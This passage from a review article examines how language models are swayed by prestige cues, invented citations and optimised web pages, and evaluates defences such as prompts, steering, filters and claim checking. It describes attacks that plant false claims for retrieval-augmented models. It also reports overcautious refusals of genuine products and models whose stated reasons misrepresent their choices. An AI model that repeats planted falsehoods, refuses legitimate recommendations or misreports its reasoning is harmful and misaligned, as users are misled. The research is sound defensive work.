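| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.8% | 11.6% | 26.4% | 28.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.9% | 15.5% | 27.6% | 32.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 33.2% | 14.0% | 44.8% | 32.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 41.9% | 35.4% | 49.0% | 42.5% |
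| Mistral 7B | 49.7% | 22.0% | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51.6% | 28.8% | 60.0% | 54.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.2% | 35.2% | 73.6% | 65.2% |

The rate also varied by subject, from 15.7% for papers on attention mechanisms to 57.8% for papers on text summarization. The three commercial models ran without step-by-step reasoning, so the results may not hold for them with reasoning switched on.

### How much of the flip rate is chance?

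The models' default settings involve some randomness, so some recommendations would have changed even with identical requests. Unlike Ye and colleagues, Jinadu and colleagues did not repeat unchanged requests to find out how many.

In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of variation in simulated medical decisions, such as whether to admit a patient. They ran each of 16 cases ten times without changing anything. Depending on the model, 2.5% to 23.7% of pairs of identical runs ended in different decisions. These were yes-or-no decisions, and a choice among ten papers could vary more, especially when several suit the question.

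Chance also makes a flip rate hard to convert into a strength of preference. If a model picks the first of two papers with probability *p* before a change and *q* after it, the expected flip rate is

*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*).

If a model picks the first paper 80% of the time, two identical requests will give different answers in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of cases. If new details lower the 80% to 70%, the answers with and without those details will differ in 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 38% of cases. A flip rate of 38% can therefore come from a change of only 10 points in how often the model picks the first paper.

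Even a harmless edit can change a model's answers. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased a sentence instead, it changed its answer to 14.1%. They recommend comparing every targeted edit with a harmless one of similar length. With this comparison, they still found a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies.

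However, chance cannot explain the whole result for research papers. If the details had no effect, the swap and the inflation should have produced the same flip rate, but the two rates differ by 17.5 points. The share of recommendations going to the papers with the highest standing also fell, from 52.1% under their own details to 32.5% after the swap. Random variation changes individual answers but leaves such shares about the same, so this 19.6-point drop, half the headline figure, is a safer minimum for the effect of the credentials.

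The models did not simply follow prestige either. Those top papers made up 30% of the candidates, so even after the swap they got slightly more than their proportional share. Only 40.9% of the recommendations that changed in the swap condition moved to a paper with higher authority. This figure could understate the influence of prestige if it compares the new choice with the first choice's standing before the swap, because most first choices were prestigious papers with few candidates above them.

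The inflation condition is closer to what a dishonest author might try, and its results are weaker than its flip rate suggests. When a recommendation changed, it moved to a paper with higher authority 68.2% of the time. But the models chose inflated papers only 1.06 times as often as expected by chance (27.1% versus 25.6%). The ratio was 1.43 for Qwen2.5 and 0.92 for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

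These inflation figures are also hard to reconcile with the study's design. A chance rate of 25.6% implies that two or three of the ten papers had inflated details, but the study describes only one. The study also says that the inflated papers were of middling standing, yet that whole group received 22.8% of recommendations, less than the 27.1% for inflated papers alone. If the group figures are right, inflating details attracted few extra recommendations, because the group received 20.8% without it.

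### What the instructions changed

The strong instruction reduced the flip rate after a swap from 44.2% to 31.4%. Most of this improvement came from the older open models. Based on the averages in the table, Llama 3.1's rate fell from 73.6% to about 51%, while GPT-5.4's fell only from 21.2% to about 20%. The instruction barely changed the flip rate for inflated details, which went from 21.8% to 21.0%.

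The mild instruction lowered the overall rate by only 2.3 points, which could be chance. For the three commercial models combined, the rate rose by a statistically significant 3.9 points, though the increase was not significant for any single model. Jinadu and colleagues conclude that a partial instruction can be worse than none for the most capable models.

The mild instruction may have a weak effect partly because it does not mention the venue, so a model could follow it fully and still rely on the venue. In a pilot with three small models, the researchers gave ten entries the same title and abstract and varied only the other details. The venue had the most influence on which entry the models picked, with 35% of the total weight, and the authors' institutions had the least, with 3%.

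That would not explain a rise. The instruction may have made the commercial models rely more on the venue, or it may have made their choices between suitable papers less consistent, which would raise the flip rate even if prestige mattered no more than before. The fall under the strong instruction is also ambiguous, because a clearer criterion could make a model's answers more consistent overall. Repeating each prompt unchanged would distinguish these explanations.

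The experiment did not establish which of the ten papers best answered each question, so the strong instruction may have made the recommendations better or worse. The researchers count any change caused by the details alone as bias, because the user asked for relevance. But reviewers at a good conference read the whole paper, while the model gets only the abstract, so the venue can provide information that the abstract does not. It is also far easier to polish an abstract than to get a paper into a leading conference. The older models that Laurito and colleagues tested favoured machine-written abstracts, so an instruction to judge only the abstract could replace a preference for prestige with a preference for machine-written prose.

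### Explanations changed more than choices

Jinadu and colleagues also counted how often the models' stated reasons mentioned authority, for instance by calling a paper highly cited.

| Prompt | Reasons that mention authority | Recommendations changed by the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 31.6% | 44.2% |
| Mild | 13.4% | 41.9% |
| Strong | 7.6% | 31.4% |

The strong instruction reduced mentions by 24.0 points and changed recommendations by 12.9. The researchers call this difference a *say-do gap* and compare it to the gap between people's stated attitudes and their behaviour, though they say they aren't claiming that models have attitudes.

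The size of the gap is uncertain. Both instructions also told the model to justify its choice on technical merit or research content alone, so mentions fell partly because the models were following an instruction about how to write the reason. The count came from a word search in which 28% of the matches were words about impact and 14% were words such as "recent", which don't necessarily refer to prestige. Chance flips also widen the gap, because an instruction about authority can't remove them. If 20 points of each flip rate were due to chance, for example, the rest would have fallen from about 24 points to 11, or by more than half.

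Under the mild prompt, mentions of authority fell by more than half but the choices barely changed, so someone who checked only the stated reasons would have concluded that the instruction worked. Mentions are also a poor guide to which model relies more on prestige. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned authority about twice as often as GPT-5.4 (17.5% versus 8.3%), but the swap changed the two models' recommendations at similar rates.

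### Warning a judge about invented citations

A prompt can also tell the model what trick to expect. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this on models that judge answers. They had Llama 3.3 70B add invented studies, institutions and scholarly jargon to the incorrect answer to each question, and left the correct answer plain. The judge had to pick the correct answer from each of 500 such pairs.

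The researchers compared the ordinary prompt with three remedies. In the first, they warned the judge about fake authority before it decided. In the second, the judge decided, examined its own verdict for bias, and decided again. In the third, a separate model trained to detect biased verdicts criticized the judge's verdict instead.

| Judge | Ordinary prompt | Warning beforehand | Self-criticism | Separate critic |
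|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% | 81.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% | 77.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% | 61.8% |

Invented citations still seem to mislead these models, which are much newer than most of the judges in earlier citation tests. The study reports no accuracy for the same pairs without the citations, so some of the errors may have another cause. But a companion test used questions from the same collection, with wrong answers that sounded certain and right ones that sounded hesitant. Opus 4.6 chose correctly 99.0% of the time in that test, and the other two judges about 93%. The judges evidently knew most of the answers, so the citations probably caused most of the errors in the table.

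The warning worked better than self-criticism because the judges often failed to identify what was wrong with their verdicts. Of the 106 pairs that Opus 4.6 got wrong, the warning corrected 62 and self-criticism corrected 28. In a typical failure, the model identified the citation as invented and the claim as false, yet still called its verdict unbiased. Self-criticism was less effective when the prompt did not name the bias. Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% when the prompt asked only about "any systematic bias".

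Every cited answer in Yin and colleagues' test was wrong, so a judge that always rejected the answer with citations would have scored 100%. The improvement could come from better judgement or from distrust of all citations. Yin and colleagues did not measure accuracy on correct answers with genuine citations.

Even a small loss of accuracy on correct cited answers could cancel the warning's benefit. Suppose the cited answer is correct in nine out of ten real cases. The warning adds 11.8 points to Opus 4.6's accuracy in the remaining tenth, but if it lowered accuracy by more than 1.3 points in the other nine tenths, the judge would make more mistakes overall. Where most cited answers are forgeries, the warning would be worth having even if it lowered accuracy on correct answers by much more.

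### Prompting and internal changes compared

Researchers can also intervene inside a model through *steering*, which adds a fixed pattern to its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Mammen and colleagues used steering to weaken the effect of endorsements.

In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) compared the effects of steering and a prompt on Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a small open model that reads images. They showed it screenshots of news articles under the names of four reputable outlets, such as Reuters, and four with poor reputations, such as the *National Enquirer*. Each article had two versions with the same facts. One named its sources and cited public records, while the other used anonymous sources and sensational language. The researchers asked the model "Is this a credible, trustworthy news source?" and compared its probabilities for "Yes" and "No".

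The study reports log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "Yes" to the probability of "No". The averages below are converted to approximate probabilities of "Yes".

| Outlet | Well-sourced version | Badly sourced version |
|---|---|---|
| Good reputation | 99% | 83% |
| Poor reputation | 27% | 1% |

The outlet's name determined whether the answer was above or below 50%. In five of the seven models in the wider study, it had more influence than the quality of the sourcing. In all seven, the quality of the sourcing had more influence than either an author's name or an expert quoted in the text.

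Liao and Cao then tried to reduce the effect in Qwen2.5-VL with a prompt and with steering. The prompt told the model to weigh only the evidence in the article and ignore the outlet. For badly sourced articles, the prompt shrank the gap between the two kinds of outlet by 89% in log-odds, while steering shrank it by 41%. The researchers still see advantages in steering because they can adjust its strength continuously and it does not rely on the model following an instruction.

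Unlike the general instructions that failed in Khan and colleagues' and Song and colleagues' tests, this prompt told the model what to use instead of the source, and the two versions of each article differed visibly in that respect.

Liao and Cao did not measure accuracy on honest, high-quality sources because the question had no correct answer on record. Based on their figures, the chance of "Yes" for well-sourced articles from reputable outlets fell from 99% to an estimated 85% with steering and 79% with the prompt. For badly sourced articles from the same outlets, it fell from 83% to 32% with steering and to about 0.1% with the prompt. So the prompt made the model much more sensitive to sourcing, while steering mostly made it less favourable to reputable outlets. The researchers applied steering only to pages from those outlets, so it could not raise the score of a well-sourced tabloid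 article.

The outlet's influence may be less of an error than the test makes it look. The question was about the news source, and an outlet's reputation is directly relevant to that. The two versions of an article also contained the same facts, so what the study calls evidence consists of in-text cues, such as named sources and public records, which anyone can invent. The prompt made the model rely 2.4 times as much on these cues and less on the outlet's name, which is hard to acquire honestly. The prompt might therefore make the model worse at judging a fabricated article with invented sources.

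### Measuring the damage to sound judgements

*Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) studied self-preference by having Llama 3.1 8B choose between its own news summaries and those of GPT-3.5. Three other models voted on which summary was better. Their votes separated the cases where Llama wrongly preferred its own summary from those where its preference was justified, so the paper could test both.

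| Method | Unjustified preference for its own summary: choices changed | Justified preference for its own summary: choices changed | Justified preference for the other summary: choices changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt about self-preference | 0% | 100% | 88% |
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% |
| Steering with averaged activations, authors shown | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Steering with averaged activations, authors hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
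| Steering with an optimised pattern, authors shown | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| Steering with an optimised pattern, authors hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |

An ideal method would change 100% of the choices in the first column and none in the other two. Averaged steering corrected nearly all the unjustified choices, but it also reversed nearly all the justified preferences for Llama's own summaries, so it mostly made the model reject its own text. *Fine-tuning*, or further training on examples, corrected only half of the unjustified choices but left about nine in ten sound choices unchanged. The examples included all three kinds of case, so the training could reward the model for keeping correct choices as well as for changing wrong ones.

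The prompt's figures may contain a mistake, because they imply that a reminder about self-preference reversed none of the wrong choices and almost all of the right ones.

This study is limited evidence about reader models because it covers one small model from 2024 and that model's preference for its own text, rather than for references or famous outlets. The three voting models may share some of Llama's preferences, although the researchers checked 283 of the votes' decisions by hand. But unlike the other three mitigation studies in this section, it measured whether choices that were already right stayed right.

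Other work on judges also suggests that some of the self-preference these methods try to remove may not exist. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), accounting for judges' uncertainty about hard cases reduced the measured preference by 67.6% to 98.8%, depending on the task. A developer who corrected for the original figure would penalise a model's own text for errors the model makes when judging any text.

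### Removing the preference or calibrating it

One argument for removing the preference is that someone who asks for the paper that best answers a question has not asked for the most famous one. Jinadu and colleagues count the influence of prestige as bias partly because users are not told about it. They also worry about a feedback loop in which assistants recommend highly cited papers, those papers gain more citations, and work by new researchers or small institutions becomes harder to find.

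Removal also takes away the reward for faking. In the kettle example, publishers of bad pages add references only because readers trust them, so if every model ignored references, publishers would have no reason to invent any to influence models. A weight of zero also never needs updating, while a calibrated weight goes out of date whenever publishers change their behaviour.

One argument for calibrating a model's preference for reputable outlets, rather than removing it, is that removal discards useful information. Liao and Cao regard most of the preference as warranted, since the model's ordering of the eight outlets closely matched a professional rating of their factual accuracy (a correlation of 0.88). The errors were limited to particular outlets, such as the *Daily Mail*, which the model scored as mildly credible despite its low professional rating. A calibrated correction would lower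 that score without changing the score for Reuters, but steering lowered the scores of the reputable outlets together.

A model that ignores one cue also has to rely on others. When it sees only a snippet or an abstract, the remaining cues may be easier to fake than the one it ignores. If none of them can show that an unfamiliar product is genuine, the model may refuse to recommend it, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did with real add-ons in SearchGEO.

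The case for making models ignore a cue is stronger when the cue is in the text and easy to fake, particularly if the model can check the content itself. For example, if a review gives a kettle's measured boiling time, a confident tone adds no evidence. For source identity, there is a better case for teaching models to weight the cue by its reliability, because reputation is harder to fake. References fall in between. A model should judge a reference it can open by what it says, and one it can't open by how often such references turn out to be honest.

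None of the methods above estimates that share. Schuster and colleagues' training against repetition came closer to a selective correction. It is unknown how Huang and colleagues' retriever correction affects accuracy.

To calibrate a cue such as references, a search company would need a sample of pages whose quality it has checked by other means. It could then count how often good and bad pages carry references and use the ratio to set how much weight the model gives references, as in the kettle example. The sample would have to come from the kinds of searches where the model will use the cue, since forged references may be rare on pages about tax law and common on pages about supplements. The company would also have to repeat the count as publishers respond to the new weight.

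## Can screening or checking pages do what debiasing cannot?

Calibration helps a model decide how far to trust a page it has already read. A search company could instead remove suspect pages before the model reads them (*screening*), or have software look up the claims and references that a page contains (*checking*). Neither requires changing the reader model. Screening takes little compute, but it relies on a page's wording, which rarely shows whether a claim is true. Checking takes extra searches and works only if they find outside evidence to compare with the claim.

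### Safety filters miss ordinary-looking misinformation

*Counter-GEO-Bench* tests screening on optimised pages that contain false claims. It starts with 1,000 search queries, each with five pages from Google's top results. For each query, Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented a false claim and rewrote one page twice. Both rewrites used the same optimisation techniques, but the honest one kept every fact, while the dishonest one stated the false claim in at least three places and backed it with invented experts, studies or customer ratings.

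An automatic check then rejected rewrites that sounded unnatural or differed too much from the original in meaning, length or perplexity. Both versions passed for 250 queries, and the researchers removed three for faulty answer keys or scoring criteria. The rewrites for the remaining 247 are probably harder to filter than typical spam, because the check had already removed the clumsy ones.

Three open models (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5 35B and Llama 4 Scout) answered each query using passages from the five pages. An answer scored 1 if it asserted the false claim, 0.5 if it hedged the claim or gave it alongside the truth, and 0 if it was correct. With no defence, 32% of answers adopted the claim outright and another 47% adopted it in part, for an average score of 55.7%.

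The researchers tested three off-the-shelf defences. IBM's Granite Guardian and Meta's Llama Guard 3 classify each passage as safe or harmful, and the system drops the harmful ones. NVIDIA's NeMo Self-Check has the reader model check whether the retrieved passages support its draft answer, and replaces the draft with a refusal if they don't. The table also includes C-GEO Guard, a filter the researchers built.

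| Filter | Average attack score | Passages blocked, false rewrite present | Passages blocked, honest rewrite present | Passages blocked, original pages only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7% | – | – | – |
| Granite Guardian | 54.0% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 52.5% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| C-GEO Guard | 29.2% | 10.3% | 2.2% | 2.3% |

The blocking rates appear to cover all the passages the model would have read, including those from the four unchanged pages. Of about 2,780 passages in each condition, Granite Guardian blocked about 17 and Llama Guard about 23 across the 247 attacks. Even if every blocked passage came from a different false page, both filters missed at least nine in ten of the false pages. They screen for toxic or otherwise prohibited content, which does not include a fluent false claim about a kettle.

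NeMo Self-Check has a different weakness, because it checks answers against retrieved text that may itself be false. If a page falsely states that a kettle boils in ten seconds, an answer that repeats this is fully supported by the text. With Qwen3.5, NeMo refused 3.2% of answers when a false page was present and 4.9% when all the pages were original. With Llama 4, it refused about 98% of answers in every condition. That cut the attack score to 0.4% but also cut accuracy on the original pages from 82.4% to 1.8%.

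The researchers also report that a filter can strengthen an attack. With Granite Guardian switched on, Llama 4's answers got worse on 74 queries and better on 57. They attribute this to the filter removing honest passages that contradicted the false claim. This could happen, but the filter blocked about 17 passages, which can account for at most about 17 of the 131 changes. Most of the others probably came from variation between runs or in the scoring. That variation also makes the small improvements from the two safety filters hard to interpret.

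### A filter trained on paired pages

C-GEO Guard is a small model that turns each passage into a vector. The researchers trained it on rewrites for queries that were not in the benchmark. Training moves the vectors of false passages closer together and away from those of honest rewrites, so the filter cannot succeed just by recognising polished prose. The researchers then averaged the vectors for each of eight kinds of manipulation, such as fake authority or invented reviews. The filter blocks a passage if its similarity to any of these averages reaches a threshold of 0.90.

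A lower threshold catches more false passages but blocks more honest ones, as a test on passages held out from training shows.

| Threshold | False passages caught | Honest rewrites blocked | Original passages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 64.6% | 1.5% | 2.6% |
| 0.84 | 89.5% | 9.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.75 | 97.9% | 20.2% | 22.5% |

If false pages are rare, most of the passages blocked would be honest, even at the strictest threshold. If 100 of 10,000 passages were false, the filter would catch about 65 of them and block about 257 of the 9,900 honest ones, so four in five blocked passages would be honest. The user might not notice, because other pages often contain the same information, and C-GEO Guard barely changed average accuracy on honest pages in the benchmark. A small shop would lose more if the filter blocked its only kettle page.

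The filter cannot check whether a claim is true, so it must rely on how false pages tend to present their claims. When GPT-5.5 rewrote the pages under the original instructions, the filter reduced Qwen3.5's attack score from 55.7% to 22.1%. Under independently written instructions, which did not require the claim to appear three times, the score fell only from 50.6% to 34.4%. The filter therefore seems to rely partly on features produced by the original instructions. The researchers did not test attackers who know about the filter and write to avoid it.

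### When the optimised page is true

In *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) treat optimising a page as an attack, even when its facts stay the same. They used seven GEO methods to rewrite one of the ten pages retrieved for each query. Their defence, GEO Defender, has a reranking stage and a writing stage.

In the reranking stage, a small model scores the ten pages and passes the top five to the reader model. The researchers trained it on sets of three pages: an original, its optimised rewrite, and another relevant page. For each page they calculated

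r = log(new ranking probability / old ranking probability).

If training lowers the probability for a rewritten kettle page from 30% to 10%, r is log(1/3), or about −1.1. Training pushes r for the rewrite below r for the other two pages. It also penalises any difference in r between those two, so that it doesn't favour one over the other.

In the writing stage, the reader model receives a list of rules about which sources to use, use only as a fallback, or ignore. The list starts empty. The reader model answers a batch of training questions, and an answer fails if it relies on the rewritten page or discards too many other sources. Another model compares the successes with the failures and proposes rules to add, refine, merge or delete. After 36 training cases, the list stays fixed and becomes part of the prompt.

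The researchers tested the defence on 616 cases with five recent models: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.7 Code. The last column compares the number of citations to unrewritten pages with the number when all ten pages were original.

| Defence | Answers that cite the rewritten page | Citations to other pages, relative to all-original results |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 87.8% |
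| Perplexity filter | 50.0% | 87.7% |
| General warning in the prompt | 47.0% | 83.3% |
| GEO Defender | 6.2% | 94.1% |

The rate was below 8% for every model, and the defence also worked on four GEO methods absent from its training. The perplexity filter did little because it flagged only 15 of the 616 rewritten pages, along with 252 other pages. With GPT-5.5, the reranker alone reduced the rate from 45.5% to 10.1%, and the rules alone to 10.4%. The rules alone also cut citations to other pages to 78.0%, so the reranker was more selective. GPT-5.5, as judge, rated the defended answers about as good on average as answers from the original pages.

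Li and colleagues accept that legitimate optimisation and manipulation use the same techniques with different intent, but their training examples label every optimised page as an attack. Their defence, GEO Defender, therefore separates optimised pages from unoptimised ones. If a shop rewrites its kettle page so that buyers can find the boiling time, GEO Defender would tend to push the page down. *Counter-GEO-Bench* would count blocking the same page as an error.

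A neutral engine would cite a rewritten page about as often as it had cited the original. Li and colleagues don't report that rate, but it was probably well above 6.2%, since half of the retrieved pages reach the model. If so, the defence penalises optimisation instead of merely cancelling its benefit. A penalty may be justified when a rewrite adds no information, because the page then gains visibility only at its rivals' expense. Some of the demoted pages may also have contained false statistics, because one of the seven methods was the original GEO technique, which sometimes invented them in earlier tests.

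### Filtering by machine authorship

A search company could also try to remove machine-written text, since models make fakes easy to produce. But the wording of a short text may not reveal whether a person or a model wrote it. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) mixed 25 real Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products with 25 written by ChatGPT's o1 model. They prompted the model to use casual language, vary the length and make occasional typing errors. The 300 British adults who judged the reviews were right 50.8% of the time, about the same as guessing. Language models did no better. People were too suspicious of positive reviews, while the models tended to classify reviews as real.

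The study used only 50 reviews, and its models were not specially trained for detection. Meng and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a model trained for the task did well, but also other studies suggesting that detectors may fail when the model that wrote the text is unknown. Longer pages give a detector more text to analyze, but the detector used to audit AI citations missed up to a third of the articles from suspect news sites.

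Even a perfect detector would show only whether a model wrote a page, not whether it is deceptive. Suppose models wrote 400 of 1,000 pages about kettles and people wrote the other 600, and that 40 of the machine-written pages and 30 of the human-written ones are deceptive. Removing all the machine-written pages would eliminate 40 deceptive pages and 360 honest ones, and the deceptive share would fall only from 7% to 5%. The honest pages removed might include one by a shop owner who used a model to write in a second language, or a manufacturer's accurate specification that a model had tidied up. False reviews that people were paid to write by hand would remain.

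Meng and colleagues recommend that review sites verify purchases instead. A seller could still buy its own kettle to review it, but each false review would then cost much more than the text alone.

### Real references that do not support the claim

Software can often check whether a cited study exists, but checking whether the study supports the sentence citing it is harder. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI answers cite pages that don't support their claims. They put 11,200 questions from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange to ten models with web search. GPT-4o mini then scored 761,495 citations against the text of the cited pages, and its scores largely agreed with those of human annotators on a sample.

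In 30.6% of citations, the cited page did not support the sentence, usually because the page did not contain the claim at all. In 27.1%, the page was an unsuitable source for the subject, such as a personal blog for a medical question.

| Model | Citations that misrepresent the page | Citations to an unsuitable kind of source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| Claude Haiku | 12.3% | 30.1% |

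A checker needs to test whether a source supports the claim and whether it is a suitable kind of source. A checker that tests only for support will approve an accurate summary of a marketing blog, while one that looks only at the kind of source will approve a government page that never mentions the claim.

Small error rates also add up over an answer. Claude Sonnet misrepresented the page in 13.1% of its citations, but because it gave about 13 citations per answer, 62.9% of its answers contained at least one such error. If errors were independent and every answer had the average number of citations, about 83% of answers would contain one, so the errors probably cluster in certain answers.

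Seo and colleagues call their rates conservative because they could retrieve fewer forum pages, which are often unsuitable sources. That reasoning supports their rate for unsuitable sources, but less clearly their rate for misrepresentation, which could be too high if the software missed some of a page's text. The study covers citations that models added to their own answers, so references that publishers put on web pages could fail more or less often. The findings still apply directly to automated checking, because a model that looks up a claim can misreport what it finds.

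Rejecting every reference that software can't open would exclude some genuine sources. Depending on the model, 2.1% to 15.5% of citations led to pages that were no longer accessible. One model cited the US government's Fifth National Climate Assessment, a genuine report and an excellent source for the question, at an address the government had since shut down.

### What checking costs

Screening adds little work. C-GEO Guard is tiny by current standards, and GEO Defender needs only a small reranker and a longer prompt. Checking adds more work with each claim. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, ChatGPT's 5.5 Instant setting ran an average of 1.5 search queries per answer. Looking up five claims with one search each would raise that average to 6.5, more than four times as many.

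If the checker also follows references, an answer that draws on ten pages with five references each requires opening 50 more pages and comparing each with the sentence that cites it. Seo and colleagues could retrieve only 58.3% of the web addresses in their study, partly because some sites block automated visitors. At that rate, the checker would be unable to open about 21 of the 50 references.

Many searches can run at once, so the delay need not grow as fast as the number of searches. Tracing a claim to its origin is slower because each step depends on the one before. A news story may cite a press release that cites a study, and the checker can't open the study until it has read the press release.

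An assistant could avoid most of this work by checking only the claims that would change its recommendation. If every kettle on a list holds 1.7 litres, capacity doesn't affect the choice. If one kettle wins because its page claims an unusually short boiling time, that claim is worth checking.

### Claims with no independent source

Checking works best when a reliable source contradicts the claim. When a search finds no evidence either way, how much that counts against the claim depends on how likely an independent source would be to exist if the claim were true. Suppose reviewers have tested 95% of genuine kettles from famous brands, 5% of those from new small makers, and no invented kettles. An assistant starts with a 50% chance that a kettle is genuine and finds no review. If the kettle is supposedly from a famous brand, the chance falls to 0.05/(0.05 + 1), or about 5%. If it is supposedly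 from a small maker, the chance falls only to 0.95/(0.95 + 1), or about 49%.

A checker that rejected every unconfirmed claim would treat these two cases alike and repeat Claude Sonnet 4.6's mistake in SearchGEO, where it dismissed real add-ons as fake. But a checker would be too lenient, like SearchGEO's defensive prompt, if it accepted any claim that two or three pages agreed on.

More searching cannot settle a claim if every page about it relies on information from the seller. The assistant can still tell the user where the claim comes from, for example by writing "the manufacturer gives a boiling time of three minutes" instead of stating the time as a fact. *Counter-GEO-Bench* leaves fact-checking against outside sources for future work, so it is unclear how many of its false claims a search would have exposed.

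### What search engines prohibit

Search companies can also penalise publishers for manipulation. Google defines spam to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". According to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026), Google published this clarification of its existing rules on 15 May 2026 and added no new ones. Sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results.

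Google prohibits practices such as hiding text from human visitors, showing search engines different content from what people see, and filling pages with repeated keywords. It also prohibits producing many pages of content mainly to manipulate rankings when the content offers users little value, "no matter how it's created". Using a model to write a page therefore does not by itself break the rules, and neither does having one rewrite an accurate kettle listing.

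Other Google rules aim to stop publishers from exploiting another site's reputation. A publisher may not buy an expired web address, such as a former government agency's, mainly to benefit from its standing in search. Google also acts against outside content placed on an established site mainly to benefit from that site's ranking. For users in the European Economic Area, it may rank the section containing that content separately from the rest of the site, while elsewhere it may penalise the pages directly.

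Several of these rules depend on the publisher's purpose, which is seldom clear from the wording of one page. A search company has other evidence, such as near-identical copies on other sites. When Google reviews outside content on an established site, it also considers whether anyone takes responsibility for the page and whether its quality matches the rest of the site. A search company therefore has a better basis for judging intent than a filter that processes only a passage.

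Microsoft's rules for its search engine Bing also distinguish optimisation from attack. Search Engine Roundtable's *Prompt Injection Added To Bing Webmaster Guidelines* (2024) reports that the rules ban pages that attempt prompt injection, with demotion or removal as the penalty. Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Updates Bing Webmaster Guidelines (A Bit)* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the guidelines also covered Microsoft's assistant, Copilot. According to Search Engine Journal, they now name GEO and describe it as work on making content eligible for use in AI answers. Microsoft's *Introducing AI Performance in Bing Webmaster Tools Public Preview* offers publishers a tool that counts how often AI answers cite their pages, and calls it an early step towards GEO tools. Microsoft evidently regards optimisation as a normal part of publishing.

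A page that one search company penalizes with a lower ranking may still appear in another company's answers. Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT mostly retrieves pages from outside Google's top results.
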